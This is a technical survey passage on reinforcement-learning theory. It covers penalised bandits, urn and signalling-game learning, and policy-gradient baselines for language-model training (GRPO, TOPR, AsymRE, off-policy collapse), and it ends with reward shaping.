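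### A penalty that fades

A small penalty for failure removes the absorbing states, but if it stays at a fixed fraction of the reward step, the learner never settles fully on A. In their paper on the penalised bandit, Lamberton and Pagès let that fraction shrink during the run. The penalty step in round n is β_n = ρ_n·α_n, where α_n is the reward step and ρ_n is the fraction. As ρ_n goes to zero, the resting point moves towards 1 and the learner can follow it.

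The penalty must fade slowly enough for the learner to be infallible. If α_n shrinks like n^(−a) and ρ_n like n^(−r), the learner is infallible when 0 < r ≤ a and a + r ≤ 1. Unlike the threshold for C, these conditions do not depend on p_A or p_B.

Near x = 0, the penalties for B's failures push x up by about (1 − p_B)β_n per round, and these pushes add up to infinity because a + r is at most 1. Random successes of B push x down, but because r is no larger than a, the accumulated noise grows no faster than the square root of the accumulated push. If a run converged to zero, the total push would eventually outweigh the noise and carry x above 1, which is impossible. The penalty's steady upward push therefore prevents x from converging to zero, without any noise at the end point.

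The fastest choice within these limits is a = r = 1/2, with both α_n and ρ_n proportional to 1/√n. The share of choices that go to B then averages about

ρ_n(1 − p_A)/(p_A − p_B),

which in the example is simply ρ_n. With ρ_n = 0.5/√n, B gets about 0.5% of choices after 10,000 rounds. A tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many rounds, compared with 100,000 times for reward-inaction with C = 1. With success rates of 0.08 and 0.06 the formula gives a B share of 1% after about five million rounds. That is slow, but it is at least feasible.

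Fading penalties also change the outcome when the actions are equally good. If ρ_n shrinks sufficiently more slowly than α_n, x converges to one half, whereas with shrinking steps alone the final split depends on chance.

### What the penalty saves

Researchers often judge such learners by regret, the number of successes a learner is expected to lose by not always picking the better action. With two actions, regret equals the gap p_A − p_B times the expected number of B choices. Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2018) point out in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* that a fallible learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the runs that end on B keep losing the full gap every round. In the example, reward-inaction with a fixed step of 0.1 ends on B in about 5% of runs, so it loses about 0.01 successes per round on average, or 100 in 10,000 rounds.

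For the penalised learner, regret grows with the sum of the ρ_n, so the designer wants the penalty to fade as fast as infallibility allows. That rate is again 1/√n, and regret then grows like √n. In the example, with ρ_n = 0.5/√n, the B choices caused by the penalty lose the learner about 20 successes in 10,000 rounds, on top of what it loses while it is still finding A. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth than √n across all success rates.

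Gadat and colleagues found a weakness in this result. Their bound for the penalised learner has the form K√n, but the constant K holds only if p_B stays a fixed distance below 1. If B almost never fails, the learner is almost never penalised for picking it, and the push away from x = 0 nearly vanishes. In their simulations, the penalised learner's worst-case regret seemed to grow slightly faster than √n.

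Their remedy is the over-penalised bandit, which has a parameter σ between 0 and 1. After a success, the learner makes the usual reward step and, with probability 1 − σ, also the small penalty step that normally follows a failure. For every σ below 1, a single constant K now covers all success rates. At σ = 0, with α_n = 0.89/√n and a penalty fraction 2.63 times smaller, they prove that regret never exceeds 31.1√(2n), or about 44√n.

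That bound is loose. Regret cannot exceed the number of rounds, so the 44√n bound is informative only after about 1,900 rounds. Simulations with slightly different steps suggest a worst case of about 0.9√n, nearly fifty times smaller.

At σ = 0 the learner makes the penalty step after every choice, whether the choice succeeded or failed, so the step carries no information about failure. It moves a little probability from the action just chosen to the other one, which is enough to prevent lock-in. In these algorithms the penalty works by forcing the learner to keep exploring, and punishing errors is only one way to do that.

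### Urns and Roth-Erev learning

Steps shrink like 1/n when a learner gives every past success equal weight. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, because the urn is fuller. Lamberton and colleagues show that this process is reward-inaction with two actions that always succeed. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final proportion of red is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

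When actions can fail, the learner adds a ball only after a success. The chance of choosing an action is then proportional to the rewards it has earned so far. Economists call this Roth-Erev learning, and psychologists call the underlying idea Herrnstein's matching law. Each step is 1 divided by the new number of balls. When B dominates, the urn gains about p_B balls per round, so the step after n rounds is close to 1/(p_B·n). This matches C = 1/p_B, the largest safe value, and the learner reaches it without knowing p_B.

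An urn that starts with one ball for A never loses that ball. After n rounds it holds at most n + 2 balls, so the chance of picking A is at least 1/(n + 2). These chances add up to infinity, so the learner keeps trying A forever.

### Two learners who must agree

That protection is not enough when two such learners depend on each other. The philosopher David Lewis described the standard case in 1969. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players get a reward if the receiver picks it. The signals have no meaning at first, so the players must develop a code.

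In the urn version, the sender has one urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for actions. Each player adds a copy of the ball just drawn after a success and changes nothing after a failure. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still uses this model.

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, the players' success rate converges to 100% with probability 1. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, each of the two possible codes emerges in half of all runs. At every point in a run, the chance of success in the next round is at least one half, and it equals one half only when the signals carry no information about the state.

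The game has many such uninformative resting points, and the proof must show that learning never ends at one of them. The usual argument works at most of them, because noise pushes the players away. But at the edges, where one state or one signal has almost no weight, the noise fades just as it does for the single learner at x = 0. Argiento and colleagues therefore handled the edges separately, by comparing the game with a Pólya urn.

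Success is no longer certain with three states. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver can only guess between two actions after signal 1, so the players succeed two thirds of the time. If the sender switched to a separate signal for each state, the receiver would still answer signal 2 with the action for state 3, and the success rate would fall to one half. Neither player gains by changing alone, so both must change to reach a better code.

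Argiento and colleagues left open whether learning could settle on such a code or only linger near it for a very long time. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that it can settle. They studied games with any number of states and signals, where all states are equally likely, and showed that the expected reward rises on average and converges. They also identified codes on which learning settles with positive probability. In these codes, several states may share a signal and one state may have several signals, but a state with several signals shares none of them with other states. The three-state code above fits this description.

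The success rate of such a code is the number of groups divided by the number of states, where a group consists of all the states and signals that the code links to one another, directly or indirectly. The three-state example has two groups and a success rate of 2/3. With eight states and eight signals, the theorem allows a code with only two groups, in which one state uses seven signals and the other seven states share one. That code succeeds 25% of the time. The proof shows that the probability of learning it is above zero but does not establish how far above.

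### How often the players get stuck

Simulations give an idea of the frequencies. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) reports 1,000 runs of a million rounds for each of three game sizes, with equally likely states.

| States and signals | Runs that failed | Success rate in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | about 2/3 |
| 4 | 21.9% | about 3/4 |
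| 8 | 59.4% | mostly between 75% and 87.5% |

*How signaling conventions are established* (2021) gives nearly the same rates. Barrett and Zollman say they counted runs with success rates below 80% as failures, but their detailed results for eight states show that the 59.4% failure rate includes every run below 87.5%. None of the eight-state runs fell below 50%, so the very poor codes that Hu and colleagues' theorem permits must be rare. The theorem proves that some runs stay stuck permanently, but it doesn't give their number, and the simulations cannot show whether a particular run was permanently stuck after a million rounds.

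Simulations that Argiento and colleagues describe suggest that when the states are not equally likely, the receiver sometimes learns to ignore the signal and always pick the action for the more common state, even in the smallest game. If that state occurs 90% of the time, the players succeed in 90% of rounds, and failures in the other 10% do not weaken the habit.

When Barrett and Zollman rewarded each success by adding two balls and punished each failure by removing one, the share of eight-state runs that failed dropped from 59.4% to 11.2%. A signal that two states share equally succeeds half the time. With rewards alone, it gains half a ball per use on average, while a signal with a single meaning gains one. With the punishment, the shared signal still gains half a ball, but the unambiguous signal gains two. A signal that three states share equally gains nothing.

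Barrett and Zollman note that the players get stuck much less often if the initial weights are small compared with the reward. Each early success then changes behaviour a great deal, and the players seem to try out more codes before settling. By contrast, larger steps increased a single reward-inaction learner's risk of getting stuck.

### Forgetting

Barrett and Zollman also tested three rules under which old successes lose their influence. One of them, a model of human learning, shrinks all the weights by a fraction each round. It also compares each reward with a reference point that rises and falls with experience, similar in role to the baseline in policy-gradient methods. In a three-state game where one state occurs 80% of the time and the others 10% each, 36.4% of runs ended with a success rate below 93% when the players forgot 0.1% per round. At 1% per round no run did, and the average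 success rate was 98.6%. At 30% per round there were again no runs below 93%, but the average dropped to 93.7%, because forgetting fast enough to avoid getting stuck can also keep the players from perfecting a good code.

The second rule replaces the running total with a weighted average of past rewards. Players choose by softmax, and a parameter sets how strongly small differences in weight affect their choices. When that parameter was low, the players chose so randomly that no three-state run reached a nearly perfect code within 10,000 rounds. When it was high, almost all runs did, including those in which the players remembered little beyond the latest result.

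The third rule, win-stay/lose-randomise, has almost no memory: a player repeats whatever last worked for a given state or signal and picks at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman proved that this rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1, for any number of states and any state probabilities, when there are equal numbers of states, signals and actions. If two states share a signal, the players sometimes fail in at least one of them, and the sender may then pick an unused signal. Once every state has its own signal, the receiver can correct its errors in the same way. Only perfect codes are absorbing, because players using any other code sometimes fail and randomise again.

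The random choice is essential. Players who always switch to the other option after a failure never reach a perfect code in the two-state game unless they start with one. Otherwise, they change together and repeat the same mistakes in a cycle. The rule is also fragile, because a single misheard signal can make both players abandon a perfect code.

Barrett and Zollman present all three rules as forms of forgetting, but each rule also penalizes failure, by lowering the weight of a failed choice or discarding it. The comparison of forgetting rates in the first rule isolates the effect of forgetting, since nothing else changed between those runs. The overall advantage of the three rules over plain urn learning could come from either the forgetting or the penalty. Penalties are also not the only way to help players reach an optimal code. Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic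 Learning and Language Emergence* replaces the single draw with a sequence of two-way decisions, and proves that the players then reach an optimal code in every game with equal numbers of states and signals.

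## Proofs for policy gradients

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a language model trained by policy gradient learns only from its successes, as an automaton does under reward-inaction. The automaton's absorbing states and the remedy of penalising failure apply only partly to the language model, because a policy gradient turns rewards and penalties into probabilities differently.

### Successes and failures push the same way on average

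The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples an answer y and moves the network's weights by

α(r − b)·g(y),

where g(y) is the gradient of log π(y), the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Averaged over the model's own answers, g(y) is zero. The reason is that π(y)·g(y) equals the gradient of π(y) itself, and since the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients cancel.

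Now let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct, g_S the average of g(y) over correct answers and g_F the average over wrong ones. The zero average means that

p·g_S = −(1 − p)·g_F.

The left side is the expected update of a model that learns only from successes (b = 0), and the right side is that of a model that learns only from failures (b = 1). In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this identity to make about two dozen weighting schemes for language models comparable.

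It is easy to check with two actions. Take p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.6 and x = 0.5 again, and let the learner adjust a single number θ, the log-odds of A. Sampling A raises θ by α(r − b)(1 − x), and sampling B lowers it by α(r − b)x. With α = 0.1, every step that isn't zero has size 0.05. Under b = 0, A succeeds in 40% of rounds and B in 30%, so θ rises by 0.005 per round on average. Under b = 1 only failures count. A fails in 10% of rounds and B in 20%, and the average rise is again 0.005. For any baseline,

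expected change in θ = α(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x).

This is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so penalties create no resting point there. With the same success rates, the reward-penalty automaton fluctuates around x = 2/3.

Any difference between learning from successes and learning from failures must therefore come from something other than the expected update. Sampling noise is one possible source. In the example, the success-only learner moves in 70% of rounds and the failure-only learner in 30%, for the same average progress, so the failure-only learner is steadier. The success-only learner is steadier when both actions mostly fail. Step size also matters, because the identity holds for a single update from a given policy. After one round the two learners have different policies and so sample differently. Clipping may not limit rises and falls in probability equally, and the optimiser can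 also treat them differently, as described below.

Changing the weight on failures can also change which prompts count most. Decugis and colleagues test a rule that divides every negative advantage by a constant δ. Combined with the identity, their formulas imply that the rule multiplies a prompt's expected update by (1 − p) + p/δ without changing its direction. With δ = 0.5, which doubles the penalties, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time gets 1.1 times its usual weight, and one it solves 90% of the time gets 1.9 times.

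### Committal baselines

Designers usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the update. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) asked in *Beyond variance reduction* whether it has any other effect. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b\*, so b\* + ε and b\* − ε give the same variance. If variance were all that mattered, the two baselines should perform alike.

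Their main results concern the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. For a softmax learner, each natural gradient update adds α(r − b)/π(a) to the score of the sampled action a. Dividing by π(a) makes the steps for rare actions very large.

Chung and colleagues tested it on three actions that always earn 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting scores of 0, 3 and 5 gave the best action a probability of 0.6%, against about 12% for the second and 88% for the worst. Some of the 15 runs ended on the action worth 0.7 when the baseline was half a point below b\*, and some also did when it was b\* itself, the choice that minimises variance. All 15 reached the best action when the baseline was half a point above b\*.

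The sign of the advantage explains this. When the baseline is low, most advantages are positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the learner keeps moving away from its latest choice. It learns more slowly but is less likely to lock in prematurely.

In a simpler test, one action always earned 1, the other always earned 0, and the baseline was −1. The advantages were then 2 and 1, so the learner reinforced even the action that earned nothing. Chung and colleagues did 100 runs of 200 rounds at each of three step sizes. The learner converged on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

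They also proved that with the natural gradient, a fixed step size and any fixed baseline below zero, the learner has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. Each time it chooses that action, the log-odds of the better one fall by at least a constant amount, so the probability of choosing the better action shrinks geometrically, as it does under reward-inaction with a fixed step size.

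The size of the offset matters as well as its sign. For the two-action problem, they showed that a baseline of b\* + ε makes the probability of the better action tend to 1 whenever ε is between −1 and 1. If ε is below −1, the policy can converge to the worse action. If ε is 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any given level, but they could not show that it stays there. With three actions, they proved that b\* can fail with positive probability while some noisier baselines succeed with probability 1. These baselines lie between the best and second-best rewards, so every draw raises the best action's probability.

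A designer normally has to know the rewards to set such a baseline. Verifiable tasks are a partial exception, because a checker usually gives the same answer the same score every time. Any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 then separates right answers from wrong ones, and the group mean is in that range whenever the group contains both.

Another remedy is to control which actions the learner tries. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient converges to the best action under any bounded baseline if a separate sampling rule keeps every action's probability from falling as fast as 1/√n and the update corrects for the difference between that rule and the policy. Forced exploration serves the same purpose in the over-penalised bandit.

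Their evidence beyond single choices comes from simulation. In a maze of four rooms, with the most valuable goal in the furthest room, natural-gradient learners with low baselines lost entropy sooner and tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, they settled on routes that reached no goal in time. With the ordinary gradient, equal offsets above and below b\* made little difference in the same maze. When the experimenters rescaled the offsets to match the size of the advantages, learners with the higher baseline earned less reward.

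### How fast is too fast

The proofs of permanent failure above apply to the natural gradient. For the ordinary gradient with two actions, however, Chung and colleagues proved that the probability of the better action tends to 1 with any bounded baseline, given suitable step sizes.

Suppose a success-only learner is close to x = 0 and keeps choosing B. The ordinary gradient lowers θ by αx after each success of B, so the step shrinks with x. The probability of A therefore falls roughly like 1/(α·p_B·n), slowly enough that the learner is certain to try A again. Under the natural gradient, the step in θ stays roughly constant and x falls geometrically.

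Mei and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called the committal rate. An action's committal rate is the largest k for which, if the learner draws that action in every round, the combined probability of all other actions after n rounds falls at least as fast as n^(−k). If an inferior action's rate is above 1, the learner may never leave it, so guaranteed success requires a rate of at most 1 for every inferior action. The ordinary softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1, and the natural gradient with positive rewards and no baseline has an infinite rate. For reward-inaction with steps of C/(n + C), the corresponding exponent is C·p_B, and the learner is safe if this is at most 1.

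*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) shows that the natural gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 when the baseline is the policy's own expected reward. The expected shortfall in reward then shrinks like 1/n. Without a baseline, the natural gradient fails with positive probability even if the learner sees each action's true average reward, so reward noise does not explain the failure. The variance is unbounded in both cases, but the baseline changes how much each sampled action shifts the policy. As B takes over, the policy's expected reward approaches B's own, so the advantage of choosing B approaches zero and B stops reinforcing itself.

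When rewards are noisy, the result requires a step size proportional to the sampled action's probability and to the gap between that action's true average reward and the policy's. Scaling by the probability cancels the division by π(a) that made the natural gradient aggressive, but the learner does not know the gap. The bound also contains the square of the lowest probability that the best action reaches during the run, so it can be very loose if that action starts out rare. GRPO's group mean estimates the same baseline, but the theorem does not cover GRPO because it uses neither the natural gradient nor this step-size rule.

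Later work by Mei and others extended the guarantee for the ordinary gradient to any number of actions and any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward. On these problems, the ordinary gradient always finds the best action in the limit, while reward-inaction with a fixed step can fail to.

The drawback is slow recovery. The table shows how many rounds the average path takes to bring A back to x = 0.5 for success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, with α = 0.1.

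| Starting probability of A | Reward-inaction automaton | Ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | about 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 345 | about 51,000 |

The softmax learner's delay grows in proportion to 1/x. Changing the baseline does not shorten it, because the average path is the same for every baseline. Chung and colleagues saw the effect in simulations, where ordinary-gradient learners with a negative baseline could stay near the worse action for the whole run. A learner that is certain to recover eventually can therefore still count as locked in for any realistic length of training.

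### What a softmax penalty does

An automaton's penalty moves a fixed fraction of the failed action's probability to the alternatives, however improbable they have become. With more than two actions, the standard reward-penalty rule adds the same amount for each alternative. A softmax penalty changes the actions' scores instead. If action y fails with an advantage of −1, the ordinary gradient lowers y's score by α(1 − π(y)) and raises the score of every other action j by α·π(j), in proportion to j's current probability.

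Suppose the learner chooses A with probability 90%, B with 9% and C with 1%, and A fails. The table shows the effect of one penalty with a step of 0.1.

| Action | Before | Automaton penalty | Softmax penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (failed) | 90% | 81% | 89.83% |
| B | 9% | 13.1% | 9.16% |
| C | 1% | 5.9% | 1.01% |

If C is the only right answer, the automaton has made the right answer nearly six times as likely, while the softmax learner has barely changed its probability. In the softmax learner, A lost little probability, and most of that went to B.

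The penalty also shrinks as the failed action becomes dominant, because both α(1 − π(y)) and the scores' effect on the probabilities shrink. If A has probability 99%, B 0.9% and C 0.1%, a failure of A lowers its probability by about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points under the automaton rule. At exactly 100%, the softmax penalty is zero. With two actions, a learner that starts with 99% probability on an action that always fails needs about 540 rounds to fall to 50%. If it starts at 99.9999%, it needs about five million.

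Penalising a less likely action when it fails can concentrate a policy further on its most likely action. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and the first fails. After one update with a step size of 0.1, their probabilities are 17.8%, 72.4% and 9.7%. The third action loses probability even though it was not penalised, because the second action's score rises much more than the third's.

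Group-relative baselines further weaken this escape from lock-in. Decugis and colleagues point out that the score of a token the model never samples changes only through these side effects, falling with each success and rising with each failure. When the advantages in a group sum to zero, as they do after GRPO subtracts the mean, these changes cancel.

The optimiser can change this. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Under plain gradient descent, a failure barely raises a very improbable token. Under Adam, Decugis and colleagues' approximation implies that all unsampled tokens move by about the same amount, in a direction that depends on whether the advantages sum to more or less than zero. If failures outweigh successes, the whole tail of the vocabulary rises together. This is closer to the automaton's evenly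 spread penalty, and it can reopen a collapsed policy, but it raises nonsense tokens as much as good alternatives. When Decugis and colleagues pushed it too far in a 7-billion-parameter model, the updates collapsed towards a single direction that no longer carried information about what separated right answers from wrong ones.

A penalty in a policy gradient lowers the probability of the answer the model has just given. Whether a better answer replaces it depends on how much probability that better answer still has, so a penalty does not guarantee that the model will escape a locked-in behaviour.

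### When the answers come from an older policy

The arguments so far assume that the learner trains on answers it has just sampled. Large training systems often generate answers with an earlier version of the model, or reuse the same answers for many updates, which is called off-policy training. The average of g(y) is then no longer zero, because the answers come from the old policy μ while the gradient is that of the current policy π. Rewarding successes is no longer equivalent to penalizing failures, and the baseline changes where training ends up.

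*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why penalising wrong answers is more dangerous than rewarding correct ones. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a fixed set of answers, REINFORCE maximises the average log π(y) over correct answers minus the average over wrong ones. The first average cannot exceed 0, because no probability exceeds 1, but the objective can still grow without limit because the log-probability of a wrong answer can fall indefinitely. In on-policy training the problem corrects itself, because an answer that becomes improbable stops appearing in the samples. With stored answers, the algorithm keeps penalising a wrong answer long after the model has stopped producing it.

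Training Llama 3 8B this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed. By the end, most outputs were degenerate and lacked an answer in the required form.

Their remedy, TOPR, keeps successes at full weight and multiplies each failure's weight by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. If the current model is a tenth as likely as the old one to give a particular wrong answer, that answer gets a tenth of the penalty. They prove that this gives the objective an upper bound, and that any positive minimum on the failures' weight would remove that bound.

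In the same experiments, training on the correct answers alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR, which still learns from failures but down-weights stale ones. Le Roux and colleagues also varied the baseline to change the share of the total weight that came from successes. Accuracy was highest when this share was about 10–20%, both on GSM8K and on harder competition problems. If half the stored answers are correct, a share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7, which gives each success a weight of 0.3 and each failure a weight of 1.7 before tapering.

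Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend moving the baseline V the other way. Their method, AsymRE, uses the advantage r − V without tapering. A lower V favours successes. With rewards of 1 and 0, the method learns only from successes at V = 0 and only from failures at V = 1.

They derive the exact outcome for a softmax learner with a separate score for each action and a fixed data policy μ. The critical value of V is the average reward in the data. Below it, the trained policy earns at least as much as the data policy and can still choose among several actions. Once V reaches it, the policy collapses, usually onto the single action with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V). That action needn't be the best one, because this quantity depends on how common an action is in the data as well as on its reward.

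*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1 and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data, for an average reward of 0.58. Yao and colleagues show that with this average as the baseline, the learner converges to the action worth 0.8. Applying Arnal and colleagues' formula to other baselines gives these results.

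| Baseline V | Share of action worth 0 | Share of action worth 0.8 | Share of action worth 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19% | 68% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.4 to 0.58 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The best action disappears when the baseline V is 0.4, well below the critical value. If the learner then generates its own new data, it cannot recover that action. With V = 0, each repetition of the process multiplies the best action's odds against its rival by 1.25, and the best action overtakes the rival in the ninth repetition. A much lower baseline is also safe but slows learning.

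In language models, Arnal and colleagues set the baseline to the group mean plus an offset δV. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths with rewards of 1 and −1 and refreshed the data policy every 250 steps. All seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed, and δV = −0.1 made training more stable. This offset tilts training only slightly towards successes, since a success gets +1.1 and a failure −0.9 in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an independent test on Qwen3-8B-Base, in which a version of AsymRE raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 48.5% in one setting, though gains varied by benchmark.

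Later papers use different sign conventions for the offset. Yao and colleagues subtract a positive number from the mean, which is the same as a negative δV. Decugis and colleagues add an offset and warn that it can make successful responses less likely on easy prompts. Their warning applies when the offset is positive, and Arnal and colleagues recommend the opposite sign.

A low baseline thus causes collapse in Chung and colleagues' work but protects against it in Arnal and colleagues'. The results differ because of how the data are chosen. An on-policy learner with a low baseline reinforces its own latest choices, which then make up more of its next samples. When a fixed policy supplies the data, the learner's choices don't affect its samples, and reinforcing whatever is in the data keeps it close to a mixture that still contains alternatives. Arnal and colleagues' theorems also use exact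 averages over the data, so they leave out the bad luck in sampling that causes wrong lock-in in an automaton, though some of that luck returns each time the data are refreshed.

Yao and colleagues point out that lowering the baseline by a constant, as AsymRE does, is mathematically the same as keeping the mean and adding a term that imitates all the old policy's answers, right or wrong. The drawback is that this also reinforces mistakes. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, the plain group mean gives each an advantage of zero, while δV = −0.1 gives each +0.1, so the model learns to repeat them slightly more often. They also find that clipping provides much of the protection against collapse in GRPO. In their tests on GSM8K, dropping the correction for old data from a clipped algorithm made almost no difference, whereas REINFORCE without clipping collapsed.

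Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) give the most formal defence of the lowered baseline in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. They treat lowering the baseline as pessimism, the principle that a learner with patchy data should assume the worst about behaviour the data rarely shows. Their guarantee for the plain group mean requires data that covers every policy the learner might consider, whereas with a lowered baseline the learner is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the data covers well, even if coverage elsewhere is poor.

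Their proof needs a KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues' main version lacks. It also concerns the policy that minimises the training loss, and does not show that gradient steps will find that policy. The theorem's offset shrinks as data accumulates. For 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, it is about 0.004, far smaller than the 0.1 that worked for Arnal and colleagues, even allowing for their wider reward scale. The theory supports the direction of the shift, but the size that stabilises a real model still has to be found by experiment.

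## Reward shaping and penalties for wrong answers

A designer can also change the rewards and leave the update rule alone, usually because success is too rare to learn from. A learner rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for progress along the way.

An agent can pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated rider that had to balance a bicycle while steering it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

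Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move loses one point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move to the right makes that move worth +2, while a move to the left still loses one point. A step right and a step back now gain one point in total, so a learner that values later rewards as much as immediate ones does better by moving back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. Adding a penalty of 3 for each move to the left fixes this, because the round trip then loses two points, as it did without the bonus.

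### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the bonuses along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so a route that returns to its starting state earns no net bonus. If the task ends in a state with potential zero, every policy receives the same total bonus, −Φ(start), so the bonuses cannot change the ranking of the policies. For smaller γ, the bonuses cancel in the same way once the later ones are discounted.

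This proves the theorem that a policy is best with the shaping exactly when it is best without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus not of this form changes the best policy in some task. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from state s by exactly Φ(s), so nearly best policies also remain nearly best.

A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come. In one test problem that Klassen describes, a learner crossing a grid loses one point per step, and its moves go as intended 80% of the time. The potential is minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. If the estimate were perfect, the best action in each state would have an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action would have a negative one. The learner would then receive a penalty immediately after each mistake and would not need to look ahead.

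However, the theorem compares finished policies and does not cover learning. In the two-action problem, the best policy is to choose A every time, but reward-inaction still ends on B in some runs. Potential-based shaping keeps A the best choice but does not ensure that any particular learner finds it.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. One learner receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its estimates start higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved by induction that the same experience changes both sets of estimates by the same amounts. Because Φ(s) is equal for all actions in a state, the gaps between the estimates for different actions are the same for both learners. Two learners that choose by those gaps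 therefore choose in the same way, whether they always take the action with the highest estimate or use softmax.

For these learners, potential-based shaping amounts to choosing the initial estimates, so it affects which behaviour the learner settles on wherever those estimates do. Wiewiora warns that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to first reach a goal. If the estimates start too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least in tasks without randomness.

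### Adding a constant to every reward

For example, a task with a single choice ends after that choice, and the potential is then zero, so shaping adds −Φ to the reward for both actions. If Φ = −1 before the choice, rewards of 1 and 0 become 2 and 1.

A learner might start with estimates of zero for A and B, pick the action with the higher estimate, and toss a coin when they are equal. The first action it tries earns at least 1 even if it fails, so that action's estimate rises above zero, the other stays at zero, and the learner never switches. Half of all runs end on B. With Φ = +1, the rewards are 0 for success and −1 for failure, and the first failure sends the learner to the other action. A is the best choice under both constants. In Wiewiora's terms, the first learner started out pessimistic about the original rewards and the second started out optimistic.

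Adding 1 to every reward creates a similar weakness in a policy-gradient learner without a baseline, because the learner then reinforces failures as well as successes. This is the same as using a baseline of −1, which led some of Chung and colleagues' runs to the worse action. The expected update does not change, but for a softmax learner at x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the typical size of a single update to the log-odds of A grows from about 0.042 to 0.088.

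The automaton is more likely to lock in to the wrong action when failures also reinforce the action taken. Suppose that p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.6, that a success moves x by a fraction 0.1 as before, and that a failure now moves x half as far towards the action that failed. The diffusion estimate of wrong lock-in from an even start rises from about 6% to about 22%.

Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, removes any constant added to every reward. Designers who use another baseline, or none, can accidentally add an offset, for example through a formatting bonus that almost every answer earns.

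### Rewards that drop to zero

A learner without a baseline can also stall because it gets no reward at all. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in simulated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. A bid below the rival's earns nothing, a bid just above it earns the most, and higher bids earn steadily less. Learning therefore pushes the bids down towards the rival's, and one further update can move most of them below it. From then on nearly every return is zero, and a zero return produces no update. Unlike the automaton that locks in on B, this learner gets no reinforcement for the behaviour it is stuck in.

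Kumar and colleagues trained REINFORCE on episodes of five auctions against a rival that always bid 5, with three runs at each of three fixed learning rates. The learner's bids started around 10, so it won at first, and it could earn at most 25 per episode. At the lowest rate, all three runs improved briefly and then fell to near zero. At the middle rate, two collapsed and one stayed low, and at the highest, none reached a useful reward. Adding a learned baseline did not change these outcomes. If every bid in a batch loses, a baseline gives all of them the same weight, and their contributions to the gradient cancel on average.

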